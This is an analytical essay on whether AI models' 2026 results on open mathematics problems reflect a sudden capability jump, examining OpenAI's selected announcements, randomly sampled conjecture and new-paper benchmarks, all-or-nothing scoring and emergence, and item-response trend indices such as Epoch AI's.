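Leech and colleagues call 9% "insanely impressive" but point out that it is well below the 45% quoted for an earlier OpenAI announcement, a figure they take from a post by Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who led FrontierMath. At 45%, the model would have produced 1,800 results instead of 372. The earlier set of problems was presumably smaller, easier or more carefully chosen, or the model had more computation per problem, since OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become five times worse. The two rates can't be used to show a trend without knowing the size of the earlier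 set and how its problems were chosen.

Success rates also vary a lot within the October set. The apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems on an AI-compiled list of the most important in mathematics. OpenAI may not have posed all 500, so the success rate on those it posed was at least 18%, about double the overall rate. Either importance is a poor guide to difficulty for this model, or OpenAI put more effort into the famous problems.

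OpenAI put more effort into at least one of the results. The zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure of giving a single agent a single prompt, which produced nearly all the others, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. That seems to exclude failures, and if each failed problem cost as much as a successful one, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. On the same basis, GPT-6 Astra's solutions on FrontierMath Erdős, where it scored 3%, cost about $10,000 each.

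OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. In its announcement, the company promises statistics on how many problems it attempted, but mentions neither a list of the roughly 3,600 on which the model made no progress nor a rule for choosing the 4,000. Nobody outside the company could rerun the model. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had helped assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company refused.

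### Why it looks like a jump

In October 2025, the ten Erdős problems that OpenAI had credited GPT-5 with solving turned out to have published solutions already. A year later, an OpenAI model had produced about 234 full solutions to open problems. Quanta Magazine reports that many mathematicians now speak of a "phase transition" in what models can do. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he no longer sees the point.

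One of the ten August results allows a more direct comparison between models. It concerns games in which two players share quantum entanglement but can't communicate, and how fast their chance of winning every game shrinks as they play more copies at once. In 2016 Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing, proved that the chance shrinks at least at a slow rate. Proving that it shrinks exponentially remained one of his favourite open problems. About a month before the announcement, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem, and it "didn't make very much progress". Astra proved the exponential rate by starting from Yuen's paper and using tools from other fields to overcome the limits of his method.

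That is one attempt by one user, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol came between the two models. The comparison covers more than a single step.

Claude's attempts at the Riemann hypothesis allow another before-and-after comparison. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove it. In November, Claude and Alpöge succeeded. The set-up changed along with the model, since a number theorist guided the second search.

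The failed August attempt raised the proven share of zeros that lie on Riemann's line from 41.6% to 67.2%, which looks like a jump by AI Impacts' definition. Brian Conrey had proved in 1989 that the share is above 40%, so human mathematicians had added less than two points in 37 years. At that pace, another 25.6 points would have taken more than 400 years, and AI Impacts calls a jump large if it exceeds 100 years of progress. But this jump is relative to the pace of human mathematicians. It doesn't show whether Claude improved suddenly or steadily, because no earlier model's attempts at the bound are on record.

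The low price of the October results is stronger evidence of a real gain in ability than any of these. The Navier–Stokes solution took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars, so its success could be due to the scale of the effort. The October results took one prompt and three hours of computation, which is within reach of ordinary subscribers, who had been trying open problems on older models all year with much less success.

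thezvi believes that OpenAI went looking for these results because Astra's scientific reasoning had jumped substantially. He compares it to Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and combine software flaws without being told where to look, whereas other models could often find the same flaws once somebody pointed them at the right piece of code. All the same, he thought outsiders didn't have enough information to tell whether Astra was a step change.

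### Why it may not be one

The best evidence against a jump came within a day or so of the August announcement. Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and it solved five in 24 hours. He used a generic prompt, gave no help and switched off internet access. He works for Anthropic, so he had a motive to make Astra look less special, but he promised to post the proofs. If his numbering follows OpenAI's list, one of the five is Yuen's quantum problem. Sol and Fable 5 also solved a sixth problem through their ordinary chat interfaces, by proving that "non-sofic" groups exist. So models that were already public could solve at least six of the ten.

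Glazer took this as support for his suspicion that Astra was no step change beyond Sol, and he attributed the ten results to a concerted effort by OpenAI. He thinks o3 and Sol were the real step changes and everything else is "the long arc of scaling". Gary Marcus was much harsher and complained that OpenAI "didn't even have a control group". thezvi agreed that the company should have given Sol the same problems with a similar budget.

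Solving five of the ten doesn't show that Fable 5 was half as good as Astra, because the ten were problems Astra had already solved, and success on a hard problem involves luck. GPT-6 Astra solved one of Bloom's problems in only one of three attempts. An equally good model would therefore miss some of the ten, and it might solve others that Astra had failed to solve. Nobody tested this because OpenAI didn't say which problems those were. But Fable 5 also didn't have to find out which problems were worth trying, and a model that solves half of a hand-picked list may still solve very few of 4,000.

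Part of the rise in solved problems comes from giving models more problems to attempt. In January, Google's Aletheia solved four of 700 Erdős problems by itself, or 0.6%. OpenAI's 234 full solutions are about 59 times as many, but its list was 5.7 times as long, so the success rate rose about tenfold over nine months and several generations of models. This comparison is rough because the two lists contain different problems. It may well understate the improvement, because Leech and colleagues describe OpenAI's problems as major ones, while many of the Erdős problems were obscure.

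Releasing results in batches makes steady work look sudden. A chart of solved problems by announcement date jumps by 372 on 6 October, but the model didn't solve them all that day. TechSpot describes it as continuing to produce proofs while mathematicians were still arguing about Navier–Stokes. The September and October announcements seem to involve the same model, in which case they reflect one advance. Comparing an internal model with an earlier public one also makes the gap between generations look wider. Astra's ten results came out on 1 August, about a month before the public got the model, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

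**Problems of similar difficulty.** Suppose that 300 problems on a list all need about the same skill. A model slightly below that level solves hardly any of them and one slightly above solves most, so a small improvement adds hundreds of results. Something like this could explain the first flood of results. OpenAI chose its August problems partly because nobody had made progress on the main result for at least a decade, but that can also mean that few people tried. An insider quoted by thezvi joked that in his own field, the AI had only beaten "dan", the one person to attempt the problem seriously in ten years. However, nobody has measured how difficulty is distributed across the 4,000 problems. The model produced no result on 91% of them, so if there is a cluster, most of the list is much harder than the problems in it.

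The Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, was also solved in stages. Human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case in 2025. OpenAI's 6 October 2026 release included the four-dimensional case, and on 18 October its model found a proof of local smoothing, which implies the conjecture in every dimension.

Claude improved a bound on the zeta function in August. The October paper then ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis places all nontrivial zeros at 1/2. Until then, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Outside experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The full hypothesis followed in November. Fast but continuous progress would produce intermediate results like these, although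 three months is very fast for a problem that had been open since 1859. Jared Duker Lichtman, a number theorist at Stanford, had already called the August results concrete evidence that "the rate of progress is steep".

The two companies have also reached the same or closely related results at nearly the same time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis too, and Anthropic's model found the central algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published its refutation. On Navier–Stokes, Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced solutions to closely related problems 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba.

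Shared causes, such as similar computing budgets and training methods, or human work that had brought a problem within reach, can explain why both companies got results at nearly the same time, whereas a leap by one company's model can't. Rumours can also explain the timing. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI turned to the open Millennium problems after hearing some, and knowing that a rival has solved a problem is a good reason to spend heavily on it. A sudden gain is still possible, because both companies could have made one in the same few months.

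Testing an older model could still settle much of this. Giving GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol the same 4,000 problems, with three hours for each and no internet access, would cost between $400,000 and $4 million at Leech and colleagues' rates. That is about what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, or less. Neither model can have trained on the October proofs, so the test would still be fair, but only OpenAI has the full list of problems.

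## Randomly sampled conjectures from recent papers

A list of solved problems can look impressive at almost any success rate. Suppose a company gives its model 4,000 open problems and the model solves 5% of them. The company can then announce 200 new theorems, as many as if the model had solved half of 400 problems.

Random sampling avoids this with little extra work. Evaluators randomly draw 200 of the 4,000 problems before the model tries any, then report every attempt. A model with a true solve rate of 5% would solve about 10 of the 200, with a standard error of about 3, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a model that solves half.

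*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses problems drawn at random from the conjectures in new mathematics papers. OpenAI, by contrast, chose its problems itself, though it gave a rough total for the attempts behind its 372 results.

### The OpenConjecture study

Their dataset, OpenConjecture, draws on arXiv, the site where most mathematicians post papers before publication. Each week a program extracts the passages that authors have marked as conjectures. GPT-5 Mini classifies each one, based on its text and the 20 lines before and after it, as an open question the authors are posing or one they are just mentioning. By 21 June 2026, 3,030 conjectures had passed this filter. The group removed 769 from papers whose main subject category wasn't mathematics, then another 337 that GPT-5.4 classified as not really open.

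That left 1,924 conjectures. Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random and then one random conjecture from each, so every paper counted equally no matter how many conjectures it contained.

OpenAI's models then had up to three tries at each conjecture. GPT-5.6 Sol went first, with the full paper and web search. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the conjectures Sol had left unresolved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that still remained. The two Pro models received the earlier attempts and the relevant definitions but no web access, because Sol had seemed to spend more effort searching the literature than working on the problem.

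| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share resolved | Median cost per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |
| All | – | 200 | 70 | 55 | 62.5% | – |

If the median costs are typical, the attempts cost about $400 in total, or roughly $3 per proposed solution. OpenAI's October results cost an estimated $100 to $1,000 each.

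No expert checked the solutions. A fresh copy of the model that produced each solution reviewed it, and about 105 of the 125 solutions (84%) passed, which is just over half of the sample. A copy may well make the same mistakes as the original. Jenne and colleagues looked through the reviews only for obvious problems, and they warn against treating these figures as a rate of newly solved open problems.

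The sample is too small to compare fields. Most of the conjectures in the pool come from combinatorics, number theory and algebraic geometry, and seven fields had only one conjecture each in the sample. The models proposed solutions to five of those seven conjectures.

Difficulty was hard to predict. Before the experiment, a language model scored each conjecture for how solvable it looked. Conjectures that the solvers later proved averaged 0.34, compared with 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Unresolved attempts in the last pass typically contained eight statements with proofs and seemed nearly finished, but longer failed attempts were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass.

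The design can't show whether the 17 conjectures GPT-6 Astra Pro solved were beyond the reach of the previous generation. Astra had two earlier attempts to work from, and 7 of its 11 proofs built on them. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro might also have solved some of the 92 conjectures on another try. Giving it the same 92 conjectures and the same notes would have been a fair comparison.

### Easy, misstated and settled conjectures

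GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of Thomas Bloom's selected Erdős problems, so a success rate above 50% on the sampled conjectures suggests that they are much easier. Many people have tried Bloom's problems, whereas a new paper's authors may never have seriously tried to prove or refute its conjectures.

The counterexamples support this. A reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted ones from the first two passes as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some conjectures about networks failed for five points joined in a ring, or for five points all joined to each other. By contrast, five of the six counterexamples from the last pass required a choice that a routine search wouldn't find.

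Other counterexamples refute a conjecture's wording but probably not its idea. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". Authors often exclude such cases without saying so, or state a condition once in the introduction and rely on it throughout the paper. According to the reviewing model, a significant portion of the counterexamples in the first two passes relied on gaps like these. Better context extraction only partly helps. Jenne and colleagues revised their extraction prompt and tried stronger models, but a reviewing model still often rated the extracted context insufficient.

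Nine of the accepted proofs settled conjectures that the original authors or others had already settled in a later preprint or revision, although three of these proofs used an independent argument. Other proofs followed almost immediately from known results.

Of the 105 accepted solutions, about 30 are off-the-shelf counterexamples and nine are proofs of conjectures that were already settled. Without them, about 65 remain, or a third of the sample. Some of those will still contain mistakes, rely on loose wording or follow easily from earlier work.

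The pool may also get harder over time. Mathematicians with access to a strong model will presumably try their conjectures on it before publishing, so conjectures with simple counterexamples, such as five points in a ring, will stop appearing. The same model would then score lower on each new snapshot.

### New papers with known answers

Two other projects use results that new papers have proved, so a correct answer exists. LemmaBench, from Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026), in *LemmaBench*, asks models to prove lemmas. One of its examples reads, "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even." Nobody can prove that without knowing what the letters mean, so a language model reads everything before the lemma in the paper and collects the missing definitions:

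- F is reciprocal if F(x) = F(1/x) for every positive x.
- G(t) = F(eᵗ).
- H(t) = G(t) + 1.

The lemma now takes one line to prove, since G(−t) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t), and the same follows for H. Most lemmas are harder, judging by the scores below. A model checks that each statement is complete, then the tested model writes a proof, and another model call judges the proof. When people checked the statements that GPT-5 had extracted and approved, 90% were complete.

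Each question in ArXivMath, the final-answer part of MathArena, has a number or formula as its answer. Since August 2026, GPT-6 Astra has screened abstracts, rejecting about 95% of papers, and written a question from the full text of each suitable one. It then checks that the question has a single answer and doesn't reveal it. A person reviews the remaining questions. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that an edition takes about $100 in model fees and a day of human work. An earlier test, *RealMath* (2025), used a similar idea to make 633 items from about 9,000 papers and could add more than 70 each month.

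As on other final-answer tests, a model can give the correct answer without a proof. An ArXivMath question from December 2025 is about networks of one-way arrows with at most four arrows at each point. It asks what share of the points one may have to delete to destroy every loop. Nearly 90% of the models' attempts gave 2/5, which comes from a familiar network of five points. The correct answer is 3/7, which comes from a symmetric network of seven points. The successful attempts found that network, but none gave a valid proof that no other network requires deleting a larger share.

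### What a recent date protects against

The main attraction of tests made from new papers is that a model can't have trained on a paper that appeared after its training data ended. However, a result can be older than the date on the paper. LemmaBench takes the latest version of each article regardless of when the first version appeared, so some lemmas may have been online for longer than the test dates suggest.

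Another difficulty is that when a company's model solves a problem, the company's later models may learn the solution before it becomes public. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematics problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. The published solutions to 55 of them credit an AI system with the key mathematics, and 46 of those involve OpenAI models. Because of this risk, *OpenFrontiers* excludes a problem for any model whose family helped to solve it.

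They also measured the effect of web access on 40 of the solved problems. Offline, seven AI agents each proved between zero and seven of them in Lean. With the live web, the best agent proved 27, nearly always after downloading the published solution. Using problems with a recent date therefore prevents this only if the model is also offline.

### Comparing generations on changing questions

Across LemmaBench's three batches so far, the best score rose from 12% to 41% in about eight months, which Peyronnet and colleagues describe as very fast progress. The scores in the table come from each model judging its own proofs.

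| Lemmas from | Best model | Its score | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 12.3% | 11.9% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5 | 29.6% | – |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 40.9% |

GPT-5 was tested both times, and its own gain accounts for the first 17 points of the rise in the record. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, gained 29 points, as much as the record did. Its April score of 40.9% excludes ten unreadable proofs, but counting them as failures still leaves a gain of 26 points. Changes in the test could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent progress.

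From February, the group discarded lemmas that cited an earlier source and used a stricter filter for incomplete statements. In April, GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5 for extracting the lemmas. The papers also differed each time. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

In April, three models tried the same lemmas, and each judged all three sets of proofs.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's proofs | Gemini 3.1's proofs | DeepSeek-R1's proofs |
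|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 30.8% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 65.8% | 69.2% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 44.2% | 40.9% |

All three judges scored GPT-5.5 higher than DeepSeek-R1, by 11 to 14 points. That is a modest lead over a model 15 months older, and less than half the rise in the best score between August and April. The choice of judge has a larger effect, changing the score for the same GPT-5.5 proofs by 25 points. In February, GPT-5's score fell from 30% to 15% when the judge had to approve every step separately. Experts have checked only 44 proofs, all from the August batch, and confirmed 67% to 83% of those the judges had accepted, depending on the model.

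ArXivMath's editions are more alike, but they still differ in difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues ran the same five models on three editions, and the average score was 75% in August, 74% in September and 67% in October. A new model tested only on the October edition would therefore look about seven points worse than if it had been tested on either of the others.

Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. In one experiment, three models each wrote 65 questions from September's papers. Gemini 4 Argon correctly answered 76% of GPT-6.1 Sol's questions but 52% of its own. The four tested models ranked in the same order on all three sets. Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores also correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4, whose questions came from human experts. The rankings are therefore much more dependable than the size of the gaps between models' scores.

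As with First Proof, running an older model on the newest batch would allow a fair comparison between generations. For LemmaBench, that would have meant running GPT-5 on the 120 April lemmas and grading it with the same judge used for GPT-5.5.

MathArena has done the reverse on BrokenArXiv, its test with false statements, by giving a newer model old questions. GPT-5.4 scored 37% on the March 2026 edition, and Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra now saturates it. By then the questions and their source papers had been public for months, so leakage could have raised Astra's score. But Astra did not claim to have proved a false statement in any of its 168 responses on the newer August edition, so the improvement looks real. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came between the two models, so the two scores can't show whether the improvement came in one step. Stanford AIMS's *MathArena Platform* has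 published models' responses to individual MathArena questions, so outsiders can look for other pairs of models that answered the same questions.

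## When the scoring rule makes progress look sudden

Even if two models answer the same questions and the answer key is right, the score can rise steeply while the underlying skill improves slowly. Most tests of research mathematics are all-or-nothing, so a proof with one fatal mistake gets the same score as a blank page. In 2023, researchers were already arguing about how much this matters, in a dispute over "emergent abilities" that started with arithmetic.

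### The arithmetic dispute

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

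Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted an answer as right only if every digit matched, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers rose suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, roughly the number of digits one would have to change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. They also tested the models on a larger set of problems, and even the smallest model got some exactly right, which showed that some of the earlier scores of zero came from asking too few questions.

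Their explanation is that an answer with L digits is right with probability about p^L, where p is the chance of getting each digit right. If p rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 points, the share of five-digit answers that are correct rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls by half a digit at each step.

Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could make small improvements look like emergence. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model just picks a label. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, since the model gets full marks as soon as it assigns the right option the highest probability. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA on the probabilities it assigned to the options, its jumps on those tasks disappeared too.

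### Twenty steps in a row

The same calculation works for proofs. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole proof is then right with probability p²⁰. The last two columns of the table show how this probability changes if the model finds and repairs half its mistakes, or if it makes ten independent attempts and a checker such as Lean picks out any correct one.

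| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right on average | Whole proof right | Half the mistakes repaired | At least one of ten attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% | 12% | 11% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 36% | 73% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 60% | 99% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% | 82% | over 99.9% |

When the model's accuracy on each step rises from 90% to 98%, a score that gives one mark per step rises by 8 points, while the all-or-nothing score rises by 55. But the 8-point rise makes the improvement look too small, because the model makes only a fifth as many mistakes as before.

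There is also a limit to how steep this curve can get, and longer proofs delay the rise without making it more sudden. Halving the rate of mistakes has about the same effect as halving the length of the proof, which turns a success rate of y² into y. The difference between y and y² is never more than a quarter, so each halving adds at most about 25 percentage points, whether the proof has 20 steps or 2,000.

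On the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the score rose from 19.5% for GPT-5 Pro to 78% for GPT-5.5 Pro. By a rough estimate, if every problem were a chain of independent steps, the rate of mistakes would have had to fall by a factor of at least 6.6. The required drop is larger if some problems are short and others long, because models solve the short ones first. All-or-nothing marking can make such an improvement look more abrupt, but it can't turn a small improvement into a rise this large.

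Repairing mistakes moves the curve earlier without making it much steeper. But if developers add a good critic to the harness just as a new model comes out, the score could go from 12% to 36% even if the model is no better at individual steps. Repeated attempts do make the curve steeper. With ten attempts, increasing per-step accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the score from 11% to 73%.

In practice, extra attempts help less than this because a model tends to fail on the same problems each time. Running GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 raised the share of problems it solved only from 29% to 46%. If it had a 29% chance of solving every problem in every run, it would have solved nearly all of them.

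### When the steps depend on each other

Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that the independence assumption isn't true. One reason is that a model may be good at some subjects and bad at others. Suppose it gets 99% of steps right on half the problems and 81% on the other half. Its average is still 90%, but it now completes 42% of the proofs instead of 12%, nearly all of them on the problems it is better at. As the model improves further, the share of proofs it completes also rises more gradually, because the two halves improve at different times.

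A proof may instead depend on one hard idea. If the model gets each of 19 routine steps right 99% of the time and finds the key idea with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.83 × q. This probability is proportional to q, so a jump in the score must come from a jump in q.

Research proofs may be closer to this second case. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) have mathematicians write problems, many at research level, and grade models' proofs of them. They report that models typically add just one unjustified assumption or false claim, which often makes the problem much easier. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus similarly tended to leave the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma. Mistakes like these happen where the problem is hard, but the formula assumes they are equally likely at every step.

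Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as more words came in. Ordinary models became less accurate after the researchers planted wrong totals in their earlier answers, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not. This effect hardly matters for an all-or-nothing score, because the first mistake already ruins the result unless the model goes back and fixes it.

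The same study shows how much small differences in accuracy per step matter over long chains of steps. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If the steps were independent, those lengths would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a test of single steps would hardly distinguish the models.

### Jumps that survive a smoother score

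Wei replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people want exact answers. Somebody who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Proofs also need to be fully correct, because a mathematician can't build on a theorem whose proof has 19 correct steps and one false one. A jump from 12% to 67% therefore matters to mathematicians even if the cause was gradual.

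Wei also pointed out that nobody had used the smooth scores to predict when the exact ones would rise sharply. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University made a similar criticism of the "mirage" paper, telling Quanta Magazine that these abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) has since made some progress, finding that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, which gives forecasters an early sign of where the threshold is.

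Other jumps remain when the score is smoother. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. On two multiple-choice exams and two versions of a set of school math word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability models gave the right option.

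They didn't repeat that check on the word problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the threshold in mathematics. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, which makes this a change in slope rather than a jump in level, at least when plotted against training loss.

The best evidence of a real jump comes from small models that researchers trained many times from different random starting points. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with addition and found that the models fell into two groups, even on a continuous score. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models learned artificial tasks abruptly, at different times in different training runs. They gained the ability when they learned which parts of the input to attend to, and copying that attention pattern into an earlier version of the model could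 produce the ability sooner. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more often.

So a single skill can appear suddenly in a model. But research mathematics needs many skills, and if they appear at different times, the total score may still rise smoothly.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

More recently, researchers have studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train reasoning models. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

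Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the multi-step explanation directly. They wrote exercises in four algebraic systems, one of them based on Rubik's cube, trained small models only on single operations, and then tested them on chains of two to five. Before training, some chains had gone unsolved in all 128 of a model's attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of these chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on that 22.6%. Including the remaining chains would lower the average to between 14% and 23%.

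In the paper's example, if training raises the accuracy of each operation from 30% to 70%, success on a chain of five rises from 0.24% to 17%. At 0.24%, a model has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts, so it looks as if it can't do the task. Measured single-step accuracy also predicted success on whole chains fairly well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96 after training. This is good evidence that, in algebra exercises, gradual improvement can look like a new ability. But the models didn't have to work out what to do at each step, which is often the hard part of research.

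All-or-nothing marking can also affect how a model learns. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, studied a popular training method that compares a model's attempts at the same problem with each other. If all the attempts are wrong, they get the same score, and the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Hard problems can therefore stay unsolved for a long time and then suddenly be solved. The scoring rule helps to cause this real jump, because the first success gives the model something to learn from.

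But the flips are less decisive than they sound. Zhu and colleagues count a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. In one continuation of the training, 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. Many of these problems probably had a low success rate, and the model happened to solve them one time and miss them the next. Failed attempts also differed in a way that a score of zero doesn't show. On problems the model was about to solve, it was less certain early in its answer about how to continue.

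*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, performance should stay near zero for a long time and then rise rapidly if the harder tasks are much harder than the easier ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) observed the same pattern on programming tasks. Averages can also hide large gains and losses on individual problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) describes two problems that a model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved the first problem in 105 attempts and the second in none.

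These studies cover arithmetic, invented algebra, competition-style problems and code. They show that both explanations are possible, but none tracked research-level proofs across model generations.

### Data that could settle it for research problems

IMProofBench comes closest. Each problem's author grades every proof from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete). GPT-5.4 completed an estimated 49% of the problems, made partial progress on 42%, and made no progress on 9%. An all-or-nothing score would give it no credit for the 42%. GPT-5.2 completed 32%. The improvement was probably gradual if GPT-5.2 had already made major progress on the problems that only GPT-5.4 completed, but a jump is more likely if it had made no progress on them.

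Grades like these are imprecise. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers, pairs of graders gave the same score 56% of the time. Partial credit can also make progress look sudden. The Olympiad-style rubric in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) awards 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one and 1 for substantial partial progress, with no scores between 1 and 6. A model that moved from partial to nearly complete proofs would gain five points at once.

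A better experiment would copy Wang and colleagues' design. Before testing, specialists would split a proof into steps. Several successive models would then try each step about 50 times, with the earlier steps given, and would also try the whole problem without help. If the success rate on each step rose gradually and the product of these rates matched the success rate on the whole problem, all-or-nothing scoring would explain the jump. If one step went from almost never solved to almost always solved between two models, the jump would be in the ability to do that step. If a model could do every step but not the whole problem, it would be missing the plan, which the list of steps provides.

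Testing steps is also much cheaper than measuring tiny success rates directly. At a 0.24% success rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 1,200 attempts. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 per problem in First Proof's October batch, so that many attempts would cost over $4,000 for one problem, not counting the marking. Testing five steps with 50 attempts each would take 250 shorter runs, and Lean could mark them if somebody wrote each step as a formal statement.

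Choosing the steps is difficult. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) points out that people often don't know how to break a task into simpler parts before they have solved it. A step that looks like one idea to a specialist may be ten small ones for a model, so an apparent jump on that step could still come from gradual improvement on the smaller ones. Models also find approaches that differ from the human proof, as ProofCouncil did on First Proof's problem 5, and a list of steps from the human proof would be little help in scoring those.

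## Trend lines fitted across model generations

Each test of research mathematics measures only a short stretch of progress, because models score near zero for a while, then improve quickly until few unsolved questions remain. To tell whether progress from 2023 to 2026 was steady, one has to combine many tests into one scale and fit lines to the scores of successive models. Epoch AI has done most of this work, using a statistical method from educational testing.

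### Turning scores into ability

An item response model gives each AI model an ability θ. Each question gets a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance of a right answer is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. With a = 1, equal steps in ability give these chances:

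| Ability minus difficulty | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Suppose each new generation of models adds one unit of ability. On a test made of such questions, the score rises by 7 points, then 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7. A researcher would see a leap if they tested only the middle generations and a slowdown if they tested only the last two. This happens on any test with a floor and a ceiling, even one that gives partial credit, so it is separate from the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Higher discrimination makes the middle steps larger. With a = 2, the same two middle steps take the score from 12% to 88% instead of from 27% to 73%.

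Researchers use a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the formula best fit the record of right and wrong answers. The models don't all have to take the same tests. If an old model and an intermediate one share an easy test, and the intermediate one shares a hard test with a new model, researchers can compare the old and new models through the intermediate one.

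The data fix only relative positions, so somebody has to choose the zero point and the unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the chances unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every a.

### How Epoch AI builds the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In June 2026 it combined Epoch AI's scores for 41 benchmarks, using a method from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded. Each benchmark gets its own S-shaped curve, and where the curve is steep, three points on the index can more than double a score. According to Epoch AI, for example, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of about 139 and solved 8% of FrontierMath's lower tiers, while GPT-5 mini on its medium setting had 142 and solved 19%.

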